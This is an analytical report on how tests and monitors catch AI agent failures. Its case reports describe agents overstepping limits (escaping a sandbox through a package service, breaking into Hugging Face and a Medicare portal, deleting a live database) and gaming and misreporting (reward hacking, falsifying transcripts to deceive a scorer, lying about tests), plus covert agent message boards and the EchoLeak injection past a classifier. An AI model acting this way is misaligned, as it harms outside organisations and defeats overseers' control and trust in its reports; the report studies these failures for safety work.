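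A simple test of the question tool could have exposed the empty replies, and another could have checked whether the agent stopped when an answer was missing. A monitor could also have compared each recorded decision with the tool's reply. The user caught the failure only after the agent had completed the false record.

### How well tests predict failures in use

If tests accurately predicted how often an agent would fail, a team could decide before release how much monitoring it needed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to improve such predictions by building tests from real conversations with ChatGPT. The method works as follows:

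1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying information removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. A separate model does the grading.
4. After release, count the same kinds in real conversations and compare them with the prediction.

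The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparisons (92%) where a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

Predicting an exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's estimates for 20 failure types with the assumption that each would stay as common as in the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 types, but its average score was no better. It was closer for eight of the 11 types whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

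The largest prediction error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model superficially uses its search tool as a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the real environment.

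This problem is likely to be greater for agents, because the result of a tool call can depend on what has happened since the original conversation. Suppose the shop tests a new refund agent on last month's emails. The orders may have been refunded since then, in which case the agent would decline to pay and the test wouldn't show what it would have done at the time. The main experiment also excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and generated only the next reply. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulated tools in agent tasks, but their main figures come from ChatGPT.

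The method is harder to apply for organisations without private records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated it with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Although the conversations were two to three years old, the predictions differed from real rates by a factor of only about three on average.

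For the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. Even the real rates came from ChatGPT, where long agent tasks are less common than in Codex. A small company that tests its agent on public chats may therefore learn something about its rude or dangerous replies but little about its wrong actions.

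Sample size also limits which failures can be found. By the 3/n rule, with 100,000 conversations, Sheahan and Carroll have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies. If the shop has only 1,000 old emails, a failure must occur in 0.3% of replies for the shop to have the same chance of seeing it.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic sample gives a misleading result if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

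The effect makes it harder to tell whether training has fixed a problem. OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Some serious failures remained. OpenAI warns that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, so the roughly 30-fold reduction could overstate the improvement in real use.

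Suppose the refund agent mishandles 5% of the requests it takes to be real, but none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test requests, it mishandles 1% of them overall (20% × 5%), but 5% of requests once customers use it. A monitor would have to stop 80% of those failures to bring the rate down to the 1% that the shop expected without a monitor.

Tests built from real conversations can reduce this problem. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in these simulated conversations as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. Developers still need invented tests for rare dangers, because a random sample of ordinary requests may contain no attempt to steal data or delete an account.

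An agent that recognises tests can also distort measurements of the monitor. If it hides its plans only when it believes the task is real, the monitor's recall will look too high on planted tasks that the agent recognises. Running the monitor on records of ordinary work avoids this particular error.

### What monitoring costs

Continuous monitoring uses computing power on every run. A commonly cited example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, models that check another model's output for policy violations. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that such classifiers can add more than 20% to the cost of running a model, but that Anthropic has since reduced this overhead from 23% to about 1%.

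Anthropic checked all traffic with a lightweight method and sent only the suspicious part to a more expensive one. For example, if the light check adds 0.5% to the cost, and the full check would add 23% if run on all traffic but runs on only 2% of it, the total added cost is about 1% (0.5% + 2% × 23%). This approach may lower recall, because the full check never runs on failures that the light check misses.

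The 1% figure applies to classifiers that look for prohibited content. A monitor that follows an agent for hours and compares its actions with outside records does a different job and may need much more computing power. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to computing overhead during development. The old Anthropic figure is therefore out of date, but monitoring can still have high overhead.

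Records also cost money to keep. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank whose agents verify new clients, storing every reasoning step, tool call and message between agents would be impractical, and several companies may hold the data without sharing it. Agents are also gaining more ways to act. The share of tools that can directly edit files, run code or make transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

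They propose monitoring high-risk agents more closely than low-risk ones. For example, a company could keep detailed records of an agent that checks loan applications and much sparser records of one that summarises meetings. They compare this with network security, where some systems log only one in every 1,000 packets of data. Sampling at that rate can reveal a common pattern, but it would give the shop only a 0.1% chance of recording any particular wrong refund.

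Staff time may be harder to reduce than computing costs. Computer security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71%. Someone reviewing an agent may also need to know about banking or medicine to judge whether a decision was reasonable.

If a monitor flagged 1% of DeepMind's million tasks and each review took five minutes, reviewers would need about 833 hours, or 21 weeks of one employee's full-time work. Better testing could reduce this burden by removing faults that would otherwise trigger the same alert repeatedly.

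### How observed failures become tests and rules

An alert is most useful if the developers fix the cause as well as the individual case. If an employee notices that the refund agent misread 5 March as 3 May, the shop can correct the payment. It can also fix the date code, add a test with that date, and require the agent to use the courier's delivery record. Only these further steps reduce the number of failures the monitor has to catch later.

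*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) examines this process over 12 weeks. One of the researchers, a software engineering professor, used coding agents to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. He inspected almost none of the agents' code. When a failure recurred, he decided whether it was an isolated defect or a sign of a missing rule. If a rule was missing, he either added a check to detect the failure or changed the design so that the failure could no longer occur.

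He kept notes on 88 events during the project, of which 35 mainly concerned new or improved checks and 20 concerned design changes. By the end, the supporting material (tests, code analysis, documentation and tools for the agents) came to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times as much as the product's own code. It included more than 13,000 test methods in one programming language and 577 analyses written for the project.

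The professor first had a group of agents review whether other agents' code respected the boundaries between parts of the system. As the project grew, these reviews became expensive and inconsistent, and violations accumulated. He then wrote a precise list of the parts and their boundaries, and replaced the reviewing agents with automatic analyses based on it. The agents' reviews were useful while he was still discovering the rules, but the automatic analyses worked better once he could state them.

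The professor also built a tool that found which rules applied to the files an agent was about to change and added them to its instructions before it started work. Until then, agents had often broken a rule, failed a check and spent time repairing the code. In the refund shop, the harness could similarly insert the rule on bank reversals when an order involves a returned payment. The shop would still need a check on the payment, because the agent might not follow the rule.

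Developers found some failures only because people used the product. Users reported that documents could pass standard accessibility checkers and still lose part of their original meaning. The professor then replaced the external checkers with a more demanding set of checks based on the accessibility standard itself. The original tests had worked as designed but measured the wrong thing, so a monitor that used the same checkers would have approved the same faulty documents.

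Turning failures into checks took considerable effort even in this small project. The total cost was about $60,000, of which $50,000 was the professor's salary. One group of recurring failures involved how the main agent coordinated its helpers. The professor ended up with 14 overlapping safeguards against these failures because each new one missed some.

The study does not measure how many defects remained or compare the project with one that used more conventional testing. It follows one experienced engineer, who also helped analyse his own work. Another researcher independently classified a sample of ten events and agreed on the main class of all ten. This agreement supports the account of what happened, but not a general claim that the method works. Davis and colleagues present the result as a theory for others to test.

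The theory also depends on someone having the authority to change the system. An employee who can only correct wrong refunds will keep seeing the same date fault. Tests based on past incidents also cover failures that somebody has already noticed, so a team still has to look for others.

### Failures that nobody noticed

Most of this evidence comes from companies reporting on agents they build, test and monitor themselves. These companies decide which incidents to publish and how to rate their severity, and they have commercial reasons to present their safeguards favourably. But they can also find problems that outsiders can't, because they have access to private records.

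A company may also overlook a serious failure by its own agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour in July's Hugging Face intrusion to realise that its own models were responsible. A statement that staff observed no serious incidents for several weeks is therefore weak evidence unless it includes an estimate of how many they would have missed.

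METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. They would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and search their training data. With that access, they could determine whether a failure began in training, in the harness or in the conditions of use. This would help explain known incidents but would not by itself reveal unnoticed ones.

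A developer can estimate how many failures a monitor misses by checking a random sample of unflagged runs against independent records. Suppose the shop's monitor has correctly flagged 500 wrong refunds and left a million other runs unflagged. Staff compare 3,000 of the unflagged runs with bank and courier records and find six more wrong refunds. That suggests there are about 2,000 wrong refunds among the million unflagged runs, and that the monitor's recall is about 20% (500 out of 2,500).

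If the staff found none, the missed-failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% under the 3/n rule, or 1,000 wrong refunds. They would have to check a larger sample to show that recall is high.

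## Case report: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Because this happened during testing, the case can't show how well monitoring makes up for inadequate testing after deployment. It does show that testing itself needs monitoring, since an agent that escapes during a test can harm outsiders. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing.

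The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never intended to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and collaborate with other agents, carried out most of the attack.

The sandbox blocked direct access to the internet. OpenAI let agents install software through Artifactory, a package service it ran on its own network. Artifactory could download from the internet, and the agents used it to get out of the sandbox.

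### What the agents did and what staff knew

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which gives times in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for each other in Artifactory during training | OpenAI reports no reaction |
| 26 May | Used Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the notes and cases of forbidden internet access |
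| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory and scanned the network | An alert led staff to the agents' message board, but they let the evaluation continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it crashed | Staff found the compromise, rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations |
| 8–10 July | Got back online, set up a new message board and found Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI reports no alert |
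| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out, while OpenAI remained unaware |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert at 12:03 led staff to start stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | None reported | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and announced it publicly |

The message board began when an agent couldn't complete a task because a file was missing, and left a note asking whether another agent had it. Others found the note and added their own. They didn't have to hack anything, because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory login. Two weeks later, agents were also exploiting a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. The team that noticed some of this in late May did not get the information to the leaders who handled the July outage.

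On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June, but staff found this out only after the service crashed on 4 July.

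The response to the crash left its underlying causes in place. On 5 and 6 July, staff took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. But when the evaluations resumed on 7 July, the agents still had tasks they couldn't solve and a shared service connected to the internet. By 00:06 on 8 July, they had reached the internet again through a different flaw. Later that day, they set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names.

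OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them found the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online and posted them on the board. At 04:38 the next day, agents extracted some secrets from a Hugging Face server, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on one. They eventually ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not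 determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face therefore dealt with the attack before OpenAI knew about it. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and said it had notified law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

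OpenAI's first effective alert came on 19 July, when agents were attacking its own research infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the alert indirectly exposed that earlier intrusion. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them. By then, nine days had passed since the first secrets leaked and a week since Hugging Face had shut the agents out, so OpenAI's monitoring did nothing to reduce the harm to Hugging Face.

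### Flaws from training and testing

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. In another task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no such function. The agent took full control of its machine to change the time, and training rewarded this too.

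OpenAI reviewed the reasoning that agents had written during training and found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the runs that produced the research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the later behaviour. That caution is reasonable, because the increase during training doesn't show how much the habit contributed to the attack. A direct test would be to train a similar model without rewarding the cheating and run it on the same evaluation.

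The agents probably also learned during training to communicate with each other. OpenAI trains some models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the research model generalised from this. In rare cases, agents without the tool left notes in shared systems, and other agents answered them. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the training run OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply.

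OpenAI also trained the research model while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. It therefore missed a chance, after the late-May observation, to repair a training environment in which agents could practise getting around their restrictions. An escape route left open during training may change how the model behaves afterwards, whereas one left open during an evaluation affects only that evaluation.

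Communication between the agents made their behaviour harder to predict from tests of a single agent. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. In a test of the first agent alone, the pause might have counted as a success. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it.

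The evaluation gave the agents a strong reason to look for a way out. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one. The longer OpenAI allowed agents to reason, the more often they joined the board.

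Some unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, but Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, so models must have passed at least 70 that they could not have solved as intended. OpenAI's scorer would have counted these as successes because it checked only the answer, not how the agent obtained it. If the estimate is right, the test results overstated the models' abilities and hid their cheating.

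Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had found a way to calculate the hidden answers. They could have passed by submitting those answers, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Guarding the answers more closely would not have removed this motive, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

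OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory. Testers can't be expected to find every such flaw, but other weaknesses were easier to foresee. Wijk and colleagues note that Artifactory was not designed to keep different users' activities separate. A test in which two isolated agents tried to exchange a message might have revealed this problem. On 19 July, agents also used a published Linux vulnerability that a check for missing security updates might have found.

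### Safeguards that OpenAI left off

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without several of its products' safeguards because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The missing safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, a system prompt (standing instructions) that encourages the model to stay within bounds, and a reviewer model that checks risky tool calls before they run.

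After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the production harness and system prompt. If the same reduction had applied to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, only about seven would have attacked it.

The result suggests that an agent's harness and instructions can matter as much as the model. But the experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the rates before and after. It attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the Codex harness in another. The word "can" also makes it unclear whether the hundredfold drop is typical or the best result. A company that connects the same model to its own harness can't assume it will get the same benefit.

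Harm also does not fall in proportion to the number of attempts. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and another was the first to run commands on a server. If either had been among the remaining seven, part of the attack might still have happened. But seven agents would have had far less chance to combine their discoveries, so the harm might have fallen by more than a factor of 100.

OpenAI also replayed some of the agents' runs through its reviewer model. In these preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. In normal use, the reviewer blocks a flagged action or asks the user to confirm it, so it might have stopped an agent before the harm occurred. OpenAI does not give the number of runs or the reviewer's false-positive rate.

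Some of these safeguards would have spoiled the evaluation. A classifier that blocks hacking tasks leaves nothing to measure, and a cautious system prompt may hide what the model can do. A monitor that only reads the agent's work and alerts staff would not interfere with the evaluation. OpenAI switched off the classifiers to measure the models' full abilities, but that goal does not explain why no chain-of-thought monitor was running.

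### Would OpenAI's monitor have raised the alarm in time?

Before the incident, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. In its post about the incident, OpenAI says its "currently deployed" monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

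A monitor could plausibly have alerted staff in time. The agents were back online just over three days before the first Hugging Face secrets leaked, so an alert within the first two days would have been early enough. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. One that found the new message board described it in its reasoning as "a covert mailbox among agents". A monitor that looks for unauthorised communication should have a good chance of recognising such a remark.

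However, the claim concerns the monitor that OpenAI had in late August. For its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It also revised and expanded its monitoring after July. Neither the post nor the technical report makes clear whether the "currently deployed" system includes the improvements made with hindsight, although that wording would allow it. They also leave unclear which action would have triggered the page and how OpenAI tested the claim.

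If it does, the claim shows only that a monitor can recognise this attack once its developers know what it looks like. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's replay of its long-horizon model's known failures and to the later replay of the July intrusion that Business Today reported.

A monitor that paged staff for every case of cheating could produce many unnecessary pages, because milder kinds, such as looking up an answer on a public website, are common in training and evaluation. OpenAI has not published a false-positive rate for its pages.

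In a fair test, OpenAI would run the monitor exactly as it was on 7 July on the July records mixed with ordinary evaluation runs. It would then report when the first page about the intrusion occurred, what triggered it, and how many other pages staff would have received before it. Nobody outside the company has run this test.

### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined the contents of the new message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth an estimated $400,000. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their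 report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

Their evidence is strong on how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. They traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimate that their transcripts cover the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. But the agreed scope excluded the May incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. OpenAI's own account is therefore the only source for what its staff knew and when.

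The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 in all. The falsified parts showed a different action from the one the agent had taken. The agents did this to convince the automatic scorer that they had solved their tasks honestly, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of the technique, but they can't rule out that they missed subtler ones.

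OpenAI's technical report says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately read. Wijk and colleagues say agents altered outputs in the transcripts they examined. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a separate record, but neither report explains the difference. As in METR's 44 earlier incidents, the agents did not manage to erase existing entries, as far as the investigators could tell, but they learned to falsify some new ones.

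A monitor that read only the recorded tool calls could therefore have approved an action that never happened. The agents' reasoning was more reliable in this case, because they wrote about their plans to falsify the record and showed little interest in hiding their thoughts. Network logs kept outside the agents' reach would also let the monitor flag mismatches, such as a harmless command in the transcript at the same moment as a logged connection to Hugging Face.

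The amount of material also forced the investigators to rely on AI for much of their analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

A model that monitors agents may likewise fail to flag a step if it accepts the agent's explanation of why the step is allowed. The agents in July also adopted goals from each other's messages, so developers should test whether their monitor still flags disallowed steps after reading a long, persuasive transcript.

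### From an alert to a decision to stop

Monitoring was incomplete in July, but OpenAI had enough information to act earlier. A team saw the problem in late May, and responders correctly identified the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Higher monitoring recall would not have helped at that point, because staff had recognised the activity and decided to let it continue. In the technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and says it is still examining how its procedures shaped the decisions.

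The changes it has announced address different kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | What went wrong | OpenAI's change |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Agents kept working on tasks that they could not solve | More scoring that rewards an agent for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely |
| Testing | A shared service gave agents a way out of the sandbox | Stronger isolation, with two separate layers of network controls, and more automated attacks on the sandbox to find flaws |
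| Monitoring coverage | No chain-of-thought monitor ran on the evaluations | Required monitoring of all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools |
| Escalation | Staff saw warning signs but did not stop the runs | Round-the-clock pages for the most severe alerts, a 30-minute pause rule and clearer authority to stop a run |

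For models in Astra's class, the monitoring requirement covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and all other tool use. This closes the most obvious gap in coverage, because the requirement now applies whether or not a model is meant for customers.

Under the pause rule, responders who receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to show that it is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the evaluation continued by default. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds concerning activity, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

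On 19 July, staff took more than five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert to start stopping the evaluation. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Staff could probably have prevented this by pausing the right runs within an hour of the alert. But the alert concerned unusual activity in Artifactory accounts. Staff connected it to ExploitGym only later, and they could not have paused the right runs before knowing which ones were responsible. OpenAI is developing tools that can identify and halt all evaluations of a particular type at once.

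It is less certain that the rule would have changed the June decision. The responders accepted that the alert was real but judged the activity tolerable, which a 30-minute test for false positives does not address. The rule would also have applied only if they had treated the alert as severe. OpenAI gives the violation of a critical security boundary as an example of a severe alert, and agents using a package service to reach other systems might qualify. The company is still writing the criteria that will decide such cases.

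At least one real incident has tested the new arrangements. In September, a model in training reached the internet, and a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes. That was much faster than in July, but one detected incident can't show how many others the system missed.

Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, with the same motives, will keep looking for holes. OpenAI is responding to this concern by training models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task, even when they find exposed credentials or other agents try to persuade them to stray. If this works, monitors will have fewer attempts to catch. But OpenAI will have to test the models on tasks they haven't seen in training, since a model may learn to avoid this kind of message board and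 still accept instructions from other agents elsewhere.

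## Case reports: six other failures and when they were noticed

OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion a week after it had ended. In six other cases from 2025 and 2026, outsiders often noticed the problem first, or the developer found it weeks later in old records. The table lists separately when the agent's developer and the public learned of each problem. Several delays are upper limits because they are measured to the latest date by which the developer must have known.

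| Case | Where the flaws entered | Who noticed | Developer learned | Detection delay | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | Permissions and model behaviour | A user | By 20 July 2025 | About two days at most | 18 July 2025 |
| EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Product design | Outside researchers | January 2025 | Does not apply (a vulnerability, not an attack) | 11 June 2025 |
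| Meta's agent gives advice that exposes data, March 2026 | Permissions and model behaviour | Unclear | Within about two hours | About two hours at most | By 26 March 2026 |
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 (US time) | Model behaviour and missing safeguards | OpenAI, in a later review | 1–12 August 2026 | About six to eight weeks | 24 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April 2026 | Test environment and model behaviour | Unclear | By 30 July 2026 | Four months at most | 30 July 2026 |
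| Google's Gemini enters three companies, May 2026 | Test environment | Unclear | By late July 2026 | Three months at most | 18 September 2026 |

### A deleted database and a bad piece of advice

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live production database during a code freeze, when it should have changed nothing. It then told him that he could not restore the earlier version, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025).

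The model had ignored the freeze, but it could delete live data only because the harness let an agent in development reach the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible". Developers could have tested the permission in minutes by trying to delete a dummy record from a production database with the agent's development credentials. The result doesn't depend on the model, so a single run is informative, whereas they would need about 300 clean runs to show that the model breaks a freeze less than 1% of the time.

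According to NDTV, Masad's reply on 20 July began, "We saw Jason's post". This suggests that Replit learned of the deletion from a customer's complaint, although an earlier internal alert is possible. Lemkin also alleged that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports, and had lied about its unit tests. If he was right, a monitor that relied on the agent's own account would have been of little use. Counting the records in the database would have revealed the loss immediately.

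Fortune lists three changes that Replit made or announced afterwards: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback systems, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. None of these is a monitor. Replit removed the dangerous permission, so a monitor no longer has to recognise the command and block it in time.

At Meta, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee followed the advice and exposed large amounts of data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

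Accounts of how long the exposure lasted differ slightly. ITPro gives over two hours, while *Incident 1471* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, gives nearly two. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) gives about two hours and reports that the exposure triggered an internal alert. It is unclear whether software or an employee noticed the exposure first.

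A test could easily have shown that the agent was able to post without approval. The bad advice was harder to anticipate, because nobody can test an agent on every technical question engineers might ask. Developers could still have run the agent on a sample of old questions and had experts look for answers that would be dangerous to follow.

A monitor on the agent's tool calls could have blocked the unapproved post. It would have detected nothing after that, because a person made the change that exposed the data. Requiring a second approval for any change that gives more people access to user data would have been more robust, because that rule applies whether the idea came from an agent, a colleague or a manual.

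The shortest delay for which the reports give a figure is two hours. But when Meta closed the access, it could not undo anything employees had already read.

### An attack that got past the filters

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. It acts less independently than the other agents here, but it has access to private data and reads text from strangers. EchoLeak, a form of prompt injection, could have made it send private data to an attacker. The attacker only needed to send one email, and the victim did not have to click on anything.

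Microsoft had runtime protection against such attacks. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the malicious email evaded a classifier built to detect injected instructions, and how the attack then got around a control on links.

Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the vulnerability before any attack on a customer came to light. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. Customers were exposed for about four months after Microsoft knew. The reports don't establish how long the vulnerability had existed before January, so we can't tell from them how long Microsoft's own tests and monitors had missed it.

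Whether a feasible test would have found EchoLeak depends on how specific the test had to be. In a blog post on the disclosure, Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, so Microsoft's developers could have known about the general danger. But the attack combined several ways around the defences, and Copilot might have passed a test that used only the older, simpler attacks.

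A design review could have found this weakness without knowing the exact attack. Willison identifies three features that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Developers can check for these before release. An assistant that reads company email can't avoid the first two, so the most practical remedy is to restrict the third.

Attackers can also search for messages that a filter misses, a problem that random failures don't pose. If a classifier catches 99% of known attacks in a test, an attacker needs only one of the remaining 1%, and can then send it to thousands of companies. Recall on old attacks can therefore be a poor guide to how well the filter works against a determined attacker.

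### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent the task of researching public spending on medicine in an internal evaluation. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and got around the portal's restrictions after the portal refused some requests. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

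The agent treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around, which was a flaw in the model's behaviour. OpenAI had also run it without the safeguards typical of its public models. The portal had weaknesses too. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* calls it a dated legacy system, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later described the breach as "not super-sophisticated".

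OpenAI could have tested for this behaviour by building imitation websites that refuse certain requests and counting how often the agent tried to get in anyway. In a sense, it had already run such a test, because the breach happened during an evaluation. OpenAI therefore had the evidence in its records from the first day, but did not act on it for weeks.

Most of the dates come from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

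| Event (Australian time) | Days since the breach |
|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal, 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's security staff see the email, 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability, 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and national security bodies learn of it | 92 |
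| The prime minister announces it, 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI found the June breach while reviewing records of billions of past evaluation and training runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack in July. Without that attack, it might have found the breach much later or not at all.

The Australian government's own systems failed to detect the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

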